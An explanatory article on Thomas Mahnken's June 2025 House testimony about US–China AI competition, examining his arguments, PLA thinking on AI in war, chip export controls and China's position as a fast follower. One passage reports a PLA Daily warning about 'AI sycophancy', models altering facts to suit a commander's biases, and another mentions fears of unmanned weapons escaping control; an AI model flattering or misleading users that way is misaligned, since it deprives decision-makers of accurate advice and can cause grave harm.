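# Thomas Mahnken's Testimony on US–China AI Competition, June 2025

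## What was the hearing, and what did Mahnken argue?

On 25 June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, a scholar of military strategy and former Pentagon official, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives about US–China competition in artificial intelligence (AI). He said the United States enters this competition from a position of strength but could lose it by slowing itself down or by letting China take its technology and data. He wanted the government to protect that technology and data while pushing for faster adoption of AI in areas vital to security and the economy. Under questioning, he also warned that China's armed forces might trust AI too much.

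The House created the committee, known for short as the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in January 2023. Its founding resolution allowed it to investigate and recommend policy but not to act on bills. Testimony there matters mainly because the members who hear it vote on AI bills elsewhere in the House.

The committee treated American leadership in AI as the goal, both in the hearing's title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and in its announcement, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), where it promised to examine how the country could outpace authoritarian regimes. According to the transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The senior Democrat, Raja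 Krishnamoorthi, agreed about the danger from China. He also showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should reach the public until someone knows it is safe.

Moolenaar wanted to hear from "both technologists and historians", and Mahnken was the closest to a historian among the three witnesses. The other two worked on AI. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and heads its policy work. Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

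Several bills came up at the hearing, and members raised most of them. Moolenaar promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to carry location verification. He and Krishnamoorthi were also introducing a No Adversarial AI Act that day, to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Beall urged Congress to consider the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop China from using restricted chips through cloud services. Mahnken mentioned no bill in his written statement. When a member asked him about the proposal, then before Congress, to stop US states from regulating AI for a period, he took no position and said he would want to know more about the details.

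### Mahnken and CSBA

Mahnken is president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington. According to his official CSBA biography, *Thomas G. Mahnken*, he was Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Policy Planning from 2006 to 2009 and helped write the Pentagon's 2006 defence review and 2008 National Defense Strategy. He also worked in the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range comparisons between the United States and its rivals, and served 24 years in the Navy Reserve. He is a research professor at Johns Hopkins University, and his books cover military innovation, arms races and the role of technology in American warfare.

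The biography lists Mahnken's fields as future warfare, long-range planning, military innovation and China, but not AI. His testimony fits that background. He treats AI as the latest technology over which two large powers compete, and makes no technical claims about what AI systems can do.

CSBA began in 1983 as the Defense Budget Project and calls itself independent and nonpartisan. It is funded by grants and contracts from governments, companies and foundations, according to CSBA's *Contributors*. Its listed sponsors from the past five years include the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Smith Richardson Foundation, the US Navy and Air Force, and the defence ministries of Japan, Taiwan and Britain. They also include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Saronic Technologies, which builds autonomous boats. Some of these companies would gain if the government bought more military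 AI, which is roughly what Mahnken recommended. That shared interest is relevant, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong, and the list doesn't give amounts or link any sponsor to the testimony.

### The written statement

Mahnken's *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) is a three-page statement with a misleading error near the top. It says the United States and China are in a long-term "techno-security cooperation" that will shape the global political order, which someone who reads only the opening could take as a call to work with Beijing. Mahnken said "competition" when he spoke, and the rest of the document makes sense only with that word. Other small errors, such as "it a high-trust society" in reference to the United States, suggest hasty typing.

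Mahnken begins by saying that the competition is vast and its boundaries poorly defined, and that it is difficult or impossible to predict how AI will develop, when and how people will adopt it, or what will follow. He calls this a fundamental point. It is in tension with the next part of his statement, which forecasts how each country will use AI. The two can be reconciled if the forecasts are about institutions, meaning that he thinks he knows what the Chinese Communist Party and American companies will want from AI but does not claim to know what it will be able to do.

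Mahnken next describes differences between the two countries, and the rest of his case depends on them. He says American innovation works best when free enterprise has room to be creative, while government shows industry what it needs by buying it (a "demand signal") and regulates where necessary. He calls China a "fast follower" that absorbs and improves what others invent. Mahnken ties these habits to social norms. He argues that because China is an authoritarian, low-trust society, its rulers will want AI that strengthens their control, and its generals, who regard war as a science, will want AI that finds the best solution to a problem. He describes the United States as a democratic, high-trust society whose companies will build AI to make individuals more effective. In his spoken testimony, he softened this slightly, calling the country a "relatively high-trust society".

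Mahnken writes that because Americans put human beings at the centre of warfare, their military culture tends to be risk-averse about new technology and weighs benefits against costs. He presents this as part of what separates the United States from China and does not suggest it should change. A few paragraphs later, though, he gives excessive caution as the first of two routes to defeat. He never says where sensible weighing of costs ends and harmful hesitation begins, which a legislator deciding on a particular rule would need to know.

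Mahnken says the United States enters the competition from "a period of great strength as an innovator", while China has joined by directing huge state resources at the problem. He argues that copying China's method would be a mistake: "We will never out-authoritarian the authoritarians." In his view, the United States could fail by letting fear guide its decisions and losing momentum until China overtakes it. It could also fail through carelessness, by continuing to let China poach its innovations and steal its data.

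Mahnken closes his statement with a remedy for each danger. He argues that the country needs a better defence against theft and data collection, which includes restricting access to data where warranted and developing countermeasures to China's efforts to acquire it. But he says defence alone cannot win, so the government must also go on the offensive with a strong demand signal for AI in areas vital to national security and economic wellbeing. The statement does not mention chips or export controls (legal limits on selling sensitive goods abroad), although the chairman and both other witnesses put them near the centre of their remarks. Mahnken discussed them only when Moolenaar asked.

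### Where the argument comes from

The statement has two footnotes, both in the passage on how the countries innovate. Both cite work by Tai Ming Cheung, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who studies China's defence technology. One cites his 2022 book on the Chinese system. The other cites *The Decisive Decade* (2023), a longer CSBA report he wrote with Mahnken, which contains most of the reasoning that the testimony leaves out.

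The report compares two "techno-security systems", meaning all the organisations in a country's industry and research base that produce key technologies for strategic, defence or dual-use (civilian and military) purposes. It concentrates on defence innovation, and on the Chinese arms industry in particular. AI is one of several emerging fields it covers, along with quantum technology and biotechnology. In his testimony, Mahnken therefore applies a framework he and Cheung had developed for defence production to AI.

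Cheung and Mahnken describe China's system as top-down. The party sets the direction, state-owned enterprises do most of the work, and officials secure compliance through administrative orders and penalties. This system produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and crewed space programme, but by design it can handle only a limited number of priority projects. Paradoxically, it is devoted to self-reliance but has depended heavily on imported technology since the 1950s. The American system is market-driven and bottom-up. Private firms lead, profit is the main incentive, and the state funds research, buys products and steps in when the need is urgent.

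The report then judges the two systems on five factors that the authors expect to decide the outcome.

| Factor | Who is ahead | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perception of external threat | China | Beijing began treating the United States as a priority threat in the late 1990s; Washington mobilised only in the late 2010s |
| Leadership and coordination | Even | The US model suits routine development; China's suits rapid catch-up and risky, early-stage technology |
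| Governance of firms and agencies | United States | Incentives work better than penalties, and China also suffers from corruption and bureaucratic fragmentation |
| Public–private partnership and civil–military integration | United States | The US model is mature, if ageing; in China private firms remain secondary |
| Self-reliance versus global engagement | United States | The US can meet its own needs and supply others; China still relies on foreign technology |

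The authors conclude that the American system is better organised for a long competition, provided that the country urgently repairs a series of structural flaws. They say it has "only a limited window of opportunity to act". Their judgement is qualitative, without numerical scores or weights, and they consider the three factors on which the United States leads especially important. A reader who thought motivation mattered more than governance could agree with every row of the table and still be less confident in the conclusion.

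The report covers the flaws at much greater length than the testimony does. In 1960 the US Defense Department paid for 36 per cent of the world's research and development; by the start of the 2020s its share was 3.6 per cent. The five largest American technology companies were spending ten times as much on research as the five largest defence contractors. Buying weapons had become slow and rigid, and a former Pentagon research chief estimated that turning an idea into a working capability took 16 years. The same passage cites Cheung's own study of four major Chinese weapons, which took 11 to 18 years, against the popular claim that China needs less than seven. Cheung and Mahnken (2022) had already warned in *The Grand Race for Techno-Security Leadership*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, that institutional decay and China's pace were steadily eroding American dominance.

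The committee heard little of this and was told instead about a period of great strength. The omission weakens Mahnken's call for a stronger demand signal, which is much easier to understand once one knows that the Pentagon has gone from the world's largest research funder to a marginal one, and that it is often a late customer for technology that began in civilian firms.

The even score on coordination raises a harder problem for the testimony. Cheung and Mahnken say the big unknown is whether coming technological change will be incremental or radical, and they think China's centralised model has an advantage in disruptive, early-stage change. According to the 2022 article, early state intervention can even work better than market support for emerging core technologies. If AI is such a technology, then by this reasoning China has an advantage in the field the hearing was about. When a member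 compared AI to the Manhattan Project, Clark answered that private companies created the frontier of AI and still build it, which is also a fair reply to this argument. But Mahnken did not raise the problem, and members who had not read the earlier work had no reason to suspect it.

The two authors also qualify the contrast on which the rest of the argument depends. They write that the balance between state and market is "blurred" in practice, especially in defence, and that what counts is how well each country gets the two to work together. Their evidence supports this. The American system grew out of federal laboratories, military research agencies and Cold War contracts. Chinese arms makers get about three-quarters of their revenue from civilian business, and between 2012 and 2020 they raised money from the stock market and state investors equal, on average, to nearly 18 per cent of the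 official defence budget. In his testimony, Mahnken acknowledges that government has a role in American innovation but does not similarly qualify his account of China by acknowledging a role for markets.

### What the statement leaves unsupported

Some of the testimony's thinness comes from the format. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Rules of the Select Committee* limits oral testimony to five minutes, and Mahnken's text is close to a script for those minutes. But the limit does not apply to written statements, and Clark told members that his written testimony expanded on his recommendations.

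Outside the footnoted passage, Mahnken offers no evidence. He calls China a low-trust society and the United States a high-trust one without citing a survey, although he derives each country's likely uses of AI partly from that difference. He gives no measure of American strength in model quality, computing power or investment. He says China poaches innovations and steals data but describes no case, even though Moolenaar had just accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of building on American models.

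Mahnken's claim that caution could let China overtake the United States matters most for legislation, but he gives the least evidence for it. He does not identify a rule that has slowed an American developer or estimate the size of the American lead. Without those two facts, members could not work out how much delay would cost the country its lead, or whether any safety measure before them would cause that much delay.

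## Why did Mahnken fear that AI could draw China into a war?

Mahnken told the hearing that AI could lead China into a war by making its leaders overconfident. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party. If officers told the party that they had used AI to work out how to take Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, the party might order an attack that failed.

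According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Mahnken said that Chinese officers look for the perfect answer, a stratagem that guarantees victory, and might come to believe that AI can find it. The United States should worry, he said, that they would "let the algorithms do the deciding for them". He was answering Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, who had asked which red lines to watch for in Chinese AI. Mahnken named no particular weapon or action. His written statement makes only the first part of this argument, that Chinese generals treat war as a science while Americans see it as more of an art.

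Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, then described a Chinese "AI Commander" that could write 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, and asked whether the United States was ready for an AI-accelerated cyberattack. Mahnken replied that the party and the PLA are betting that AI will show them "how to crack Taiwan", while Americans are betting that it will help people make better judgements. He was more afraid that the Chinese would delude themselves than that they would be right, and said AI might be a way for them "to not win a war but get into a war".

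For AI to cause a war in this way, the PLA has to believe that military problems have correct answers and that AI can supply them. China's leaders then have to trust those answers enough to attack, and the answers have to be wrong. Mahnken offered the committee no evidence for any of this. Researchers who read Chinese military writing have collected a good deal of evidence about what officers believe about AI, but much less about what might persuade China's leaders to fight.

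### War as a science

The PLA is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised warfare", in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes it as the last of three stages of modernisation. The PLA first acquires modern weapons, then links them with information technology, and finally uses AI to manage the data and speed up decisions. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, credits a 2020 book from China's National Defense University with making intelligentised warfare the dominant idea in PLA doctrine. The book's title, *Science of Military Strategy*, itself gives Mahnken some support.

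In 2026, the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University argued in a leading defence journal that algorithms should generate optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*.

But Mahnken drew the contrast too sharply. A week before he testified, a writer in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, compared new equipment to a violin and said that the player's skill is what really matters. That is close to the view of war that Mahnken called American. Americans have made large claims for AI too. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, said in 2017 that it might change the nature of war (Takagi 2025, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*). Wang and colleagues conclude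 that the PLA's interests in military AI do not differ markedly from those of other countries.

Ben Noon and Chris Bassler, who have ties to Mahnken's think tank, had earlier described a more useful difference in CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*. They argue that Chinese theorists want AI to strengthen highly centralised command, which could make it vulnerable. They think the United States might gain an edge from "mission command", the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them decide how to achieve it. On this account, a bad AI-generated plan would be a problem in the PLA because few people would have the authority to depart from it. Outsiders can check this claim about organisation more easily than a claim about how a whole military culture thinks.

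André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked Mahnken about AI and propaganda. Mahnken's answer suggests that the PLA relies on more than calculation. He said that the Chinese Communist Party won the civil war through political mobilisation and propaganda, and that it still treats influencing minds and winning battles as one enterprise, whereas Americans separate them. PLA writing on AI fits this description. Takagi found 14 articles on "cognitive domain operations", whose authors want to use data about people's habits to target them with disinformation, much as companies target advertisements.

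An invasion of Taiwan looks easier if planners think they can break the island's will to resist. But will is among the hardest things in war to calculate. If a planner tells a computer that Taiwan will surrender within a week, the "optimum" plan it produces can be no better than that guess.

### What PLA authors expect AI to decide

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, studied whether the PLA was overestimating AI. He read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 referred to intelligentisation. Of those, 40 discussed military decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive operations and 10 battlefield awareness.

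Some of the authors expect AI to take over decisions in three phases. At first it would only advise. An officer planning an operation could ask a language model trained on many ancient wars which of them resembled the current situation. Later, the officer would give the model general guidance and receive a complete operational plan. In the last phase, AI would run the whole process from planning to combat and dominate decisions on the battlefield.

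Their reasons for expecting that last phase are weak in much the way Mahnken feared. One is that AI scored better than 90 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, so it might surpass most commanders too. Another is that AlphaZero, a program that learned without studying human games, beat AlphaGo, which had already beaten people at the board game Go. But an exam has an answer key, and Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, while a war has none of these.

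*PLA Daily* also published many doubts. Authors warned that battlefield data are incomplete and full of enemy deception, that language models give random answers on military subjects missing from their training data, and that unmanned weapons could escape control. Some feared that operations would move faster than political decisions and escalate a crisis by accident. Several wanted people to keep control, and some said that humans would always decide who wins.

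The writers Takagi describes justify pressing on despite these dangers partly with a story about horses. London once had so many horses that the manure in its streets seemed an insoluble problem, until cars replaced them. The writers suggest that AI may likewise bring new forms of war in which today's objections no longer matter. Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's limits and knows that its reforms may rest on an overestimate. His evidence supports that, but it also shows how someone can list every danger and remain overconfident, since the reasoning in the horse story could be used to excuse almost any known defect.

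Wang and colleagues covered a later period, from January 2024 to July 2025. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries, along with statements by senior officers. The journal articles came from 16 academic journals in which PLA researchers publish, though the PLA does not run all of them. Most of the work concerned "kill chains", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and logistics came a distant second. Researchers were working on recognising targets, planning missile paths and coordinating swarms of drones, which they could do without believing that AI can solve a war.

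The RAND team found that Chinese military analysts do not regard AI as a "silver bullet" for clear decisions. Some analysts wrote that AI would change the fog of war without removing it. Others worried about false outputs, enemy tampering and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system presents and misses other explanations. The team found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and no evidence of systems in use.

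One gap in this literature supports Mahnken's view. The RAND team found little about escalation, the process by which a crisis or limited fight grows into a larger one, whereas Takagi found explicit warnings about it in the 2023 newspaper articles. This may not mean that the PLA lost interest, because the two studies examined different kinds of writing, and Wang and colleagues allow that officers may discuss escalation in classified journals or leave it to civilians. A more basic limit of both studies is that published articles may not match what the PLA does or what its commanders privately believe.

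Other research suggests that the PLA has long expected people and machines to share decisions. Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found PLA authors predicting that AI and officers would each make up for what the other lacked. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development, but a distant one. There are signs that it is getting closer. In April 2026, CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* relayed a claim that the PLA had begun using a decision-support agent at battalion level. The outlet is a weak source, however, and decisions about going to war are not made at that level.

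### From a plan to a war

Mahnken gave the committee two different warnings. He told Dunn that the Chinese might let algorithms decide, and told Nunn that AI might deceive the people who decide. The warning to Dunn is less convincing, at least for the choice to go to war. Chen explains in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that only the party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun". A party so determined to control its army has strong reasons not to let software decide whether to go to war.

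The principle doesn't protect against bad advice, though, and AI could make advice worse in several ways. The PLA lacks recent experience of war, and NBR describes plans to use AI-enabled simulations both to train its forces and to produce data for a future "command brain". If the simulations contain the PLA's own mistaken assumptions, a system trained on them will learn those assumptions as if they came from real combat. The PLA also has a low opinion of some of its officers, and uses the phrase "five incapables" for areas in which they often struggle, including judging a situation and making decisions independently. Wang and colleagues think advanced AI could appeal to the PLA as a remedy. A leader who distrusts his officers may well prefer AI's advice to theirs.

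Flattery by AI is another danger. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reported that in June 2026 *PLA Daily*, the PLA's own newspaper, warned of "AI sycophancy" and called for action against models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. A commander who hoped an attack would succeed might get that answer from such a model, which is very close to what Mahnken feared. The warning suggests that at least some people in the PLA see the problem, but they may not prevail. Two months later Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argued that China's leader, Xi Jinping, was putting pressure on the PLA's long-standing promise that AI will not replace commanders.

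This makes Mahnken's fear plausible, but it doesn't show that AI has made any Chinese leader readier to attack Taiwan. He also assumed that the errors would make Chinese leaders too optimistic. A good simulation might instead show how many ships an invasion would lose, and Beijing might decide to wait. Whether AI makes an attack more or less likely probably depends less on the software than on whether officers dare to pass on discouraging results.

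### Nunn's 10,000 battle plans

Nunn gave no source for his "AI Commander", and his description seems to combine two projects. The number probably comes from Xi'an Technological University, which announced work on military simulation six weeks before the hearing. According to GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), Professor Fu Yanfang's team used a DeepSeek model to generate scenarios for simulated battles. The university said the system could produce 10,000 possibilities in 48 seconds, while a commander would need 48 hours to arrange a scenario by hand. Reuters later reported the same figures but could not verify them.

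The name belongs to a different system, which scientists at the PLA's Joint Operations College described in 2024 as a virtual commander that imitates a human commander's experience, personality and even flaws. Chen reports that it has supreme command in large computer war games but operates only inside a laboratory, because China forbids AI from leading its armed forces.

A scenario sets out the terrain, forces and course of events for an exercise. Ten thousand of them would give officers plenty to practise on but wouldn't show which plan would take Taiwan. The university also claimed an upgrade in everything from tactical planning to real-time decision-making, but it listed battlefield validation among its future plans. Neither Mahnken nor Nunn questioned the university's publicity, although they were discussing the danger of believing too much in AI. Mahnken even credited Nunn with the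 phrase "the optimum answer", which was Mahnken's own.

### The American side of the contrast

Mahnken told Dunn that Americans tend to put humans at the center of decision-making. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives reason to doubt how much protection this offers. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, and planners may have chosen some long before, so the rate alone does not show how much attention each one received.

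One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

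If the officials are right about over-reliance, keeping a human in charge of the final decision did not prevent it. If Palantir is right that old intelligence was at fault, people still approved the strike. Either way, Mahnken made too much of the difference between the two militaries. The case is less relevant to his main fear, since Minab concerns how Americans fought a war and not why they began one. But it supports Nunn's reply at the hearing that Americans also need to be clear-eyed about what to expect from AI. Less than three months after the war began, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon's AI strategy would win because it was built on seven years of lessons from Maven and later projects.

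### Was it an answer to Nunn?

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called Mahnken's fear "such a bizarre thing to worry about" and complained that it did not answer the question about American readiness. He assumed the honest answer was "mostly no".

He was right that Mahnken had not answered. Nunn asked about American defences against a cyberattack, and Mahnken talked about Chinese psychology. The question was still relevant a year later. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members and staff of the same committee had to respond to AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis.

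Mowshowitz gave no argument for the word "bizarre", which is harder to defend. A government that expects to win has more reason to fight, and new weapons have misled strategists before. Takagi gives the example of the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet and his followers, who argued in the 1920s that bombers alone could break an enemy's will. In the Second World War no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. The worry also matters for deterrence, because American strength prevents a war only if Beijing recognises it. An AI system that told Chinese leaders what they wanted to hear could hide that strength from them.

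Mahnken came closer to discussing readiness in a remark to another member, Dusty Johnson of South Dakota. Johnson had asked Mark Beall whether putting data centres abroad was risky. Mahnken later added that data centres are large, valuable infrastructure that enemies will target in various ways, wherever they are. He did not say what protection they need or who should pay for it.

Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University, cited by Wang and colleagues, have reached a similar conclusion about their own side. They worry that adversaries will attack the computing centres and power plants that military AI needs. A plan for taking Taiwan that relied on AI to make adjustments during the fighting would depend on those sites surviving.

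## What did he want the government to do, and what has happened since?

Mahnken wanted the government to buy and use more AI, guard American data, slow China down and offer allies a democratic alternative to Chinese technology. He named no agency, budget or deadline. Since then Washington has allowed some advanced chips into China, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to passing much stricter controls. His description of China as a "fast follower" still fits its best AI models, which trail American ones by several months, but not its strategy for putting AI to use.

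### The recommendations

Mahnken came closest to requesting spending when he called for a strong demand signal. His written statement applied this to the adoption of AI, and when he spoke he added development. The government could send such a signal through Pentagon contracts, guaranteed purchases or subsidies for hospitals and factories, but he didn't choose among them, and each would help different firms. Spending more through the slow, rigid buying system that he and Cheung had criticised might not get AI to soldiers any sooner.

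Mahnken's proposed restrictions and countermeasures for data were no more specific. In his spoken testimony, he extended the countermeasures to infrastructure. He never said which data he meant, although citizens' medical records, government files, an AI company's trade secrets and the text its models produce all need different kinds of protection. For example, a privacy law would not stop an engineer from copying his employer's files.

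Mahnken told Moolenaar that export controls were "extremely important", according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP. But he said the country would need other measures too, because the Chinese and others would improve over time. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what the United States absolutely must do that it was not doing. Mahnken answered that government should try to slow the Chinese down, and that some measures had already passed while others were under consideration. Moran had just mentioned the Remote Access Security Act, but Mahnken did not say whether he supported it.

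Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how the United States could work with allies to deny Beijing critical inputs without harming the allies' own innovation. Mahnken replied that China exports technology that promotes authoritarianism, and that America should offer its friends a democratic alternative that would leave them with greater sovereignty. His reply was an argument for exporting American AI and did not answer her question about inputs. The point about sovereignty also needs more support than he gave it. A country that rents an American model through the internet depends on an American company. It would have more control if it downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, but the best downloadable models are Chinese.

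### The nuclear comparison

Moolenaar asked what the Cold War could teach about controlling technology. Mahnken said that export controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the relevant technologies, data and know-how were well defined and very few people had them. He added that North Korea and Iran had still since reached or passed the nuclear threshold. He didn't say whether AI meets either condition, and Moolenaar moved on to another witness.

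Both conditions hold fairly well for the machines that make advanced chips. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, pointed out at the hearing that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading-edge chips require. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to the same committee ten months after Mahnken, says that Chinese factories without these machines have to pattern each layer several times on older ones to get fine circuits. The repeated patterning spoils many chips and makes the rest expensive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

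Finished chips are harder to control because they have many buyers, even though only a few companies design them. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Deciding which chips to restrict has also been difficult. Torres said he had heard that the original 2022 rules limited computing power but still let China buy chips with more memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data) than the best processors. Clark replied that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design and monitor the rules.

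The comparison with a bomb mostly fails for the models themselves. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Many Chinese labs publish their weights. Researchers also publish many of their methods, and Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Some know-how is secret but still hard to protect. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, describes how a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about AI. People can also acquire some of a model's abilities by asking it a great many questions.

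Mahnken's two conditions therefore strongly support controlling chipmaking equipment, give weaker support for controlling chips, and offer very little reason to expect that knowledge of AI can be kept inside the United States. His answer also left out a drawback. Chan argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed Beijing into an all-out effort to make its own chips, which may speed up that industry over the longer run. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese firms had 41 per cent. The controls can't explain all of this change, since China set ambitious targets for its chip industry in 2014. But Mahnken's prediction that the Chinese would get better has come true, and the controls he supported are probably part of the reason.

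### Is China a fast follower?

China's leading models are close behind America's, though the gap depends on the test. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one whose weights can be downloaded), was about three months behind the best public closed models, whose weights are private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, about the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

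These figures may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, has argued that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. Yet Lambert was surprised that the margin had not grown, given how much more computing power the closed labs have.

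American companies say that China keeps up partly by "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of this in a February 2026 memo to the committee Mahnken had testified before, and Google, Anthropic and xAI have made similar charges. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, a Chinese developer. These companies are accusing their competitors, and most of the evidence is in their own logs. But the charges are detailed and come from several rival companies, and Chan, who is more sceptical than Mahmood about how much distillation explains, also treats the campaigns as real and serious.

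Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda, goes further. He says Chinese AI is "largely founded on" distillation, and argues that if China were innovating independently, it would be very unlikely to stay the same few months behind year after year. This inference is weak, because labs that read the same papers and use similar methods, but have fewer chips, could also stay a fairly constant distance behind. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

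Chan's account is more convincing. Chan says that distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Most of these save computing power, which Chinese labs are short of. DeepSeek found a way to use less computing power for "attention", the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another, and other Chinese labs adopted it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, developed another method that lets a model work with very long texts using much less computing power. The second half of Mahnken's definition, that China improves on what it absorbs, is as important as the first.

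The label is least useful for describing China's wider strategy. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers' main aim is to spread good, cheap AI through manufacturing, medicine, education and government, and to put it into robots and vehicles, rather than to build AI that matches people at everything. The difference in spending reflects different resources as well as different aims. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Yet developers have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

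Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in self-driving cars, and says American firms have some of the best AI for robots, although they may struggle to manufacture robots on China's scale. But China has its own plan, which is to give its models away and build factories to put them into machines. That makes Mahnken's call for faster adoption more urgent than his testimony made it seem, because adoption is where the United States can least assume that China is behind.

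### Can the leader run away from a follower?

In his commentary on the hearing, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Mahnken had not worked out the implications of his own premise that China is a fast follower. If that is true, Mowshowitz argued, America should ask what helps China follow. America can't respond by speeding up every time China catches up, because China will then follow at the faster pace. He added that no one facing such a rival would want to give away their top technology.

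The best reply is that a lead can be valuable even if it never grows. Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A country that is always four months ahead can use each new ability for four months before its rival can. In cybersecurity, that might be enough time to find and repair weaknesses in a power grid before an opponent's model could find them.

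This works only if the country uses the time. If the Pentagon takes two years to buy a model, a four-month lead doesn't help it. So the reply supports Mahnken's case for adoption much better than it supports a faster race to build new models, and he did not separate the two in his testimony. Adoption is also harder to copy than a model. China can train a model on the outputs of an American one, but that wouldn't give its officers the experience American officers gain from working with the original.

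Mowshowitz's objection also points to a problem with Mahnken's warning that caution could let China overtake the United States. A country that only copies the leader cannot overtake it, because there is less to copy when the leader slows down. China could pull ahead only if its labs can make advances on their own. Chan's evidence suggests that to some extent they can, so the danger is real. But the better Chinese labs are at making their own advances, the less Mahnken's description of China as a follower explains their progress, and the less the United States would gain from protecting its ideas.

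### What the government has done

The armed forces have continued to adopt AI, as their heavy use of Maven against Iran showed. But most of the seven years of experience behind the Pentagon's AI strategy came before Mahnken testified, so he was urging the government to continue what it was already doing. Heavy wartime use of one system also doesn't show that the Pentagon now buys commercial technology more quickly, which a stronger demand signal would need to achieve.

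On protecting technology, prosecutors won the Ding case, but Mahmood says private companies have so far led the effort against distillation. They are sharing information to stop it, and OpenAI has asked the government to help set standards.

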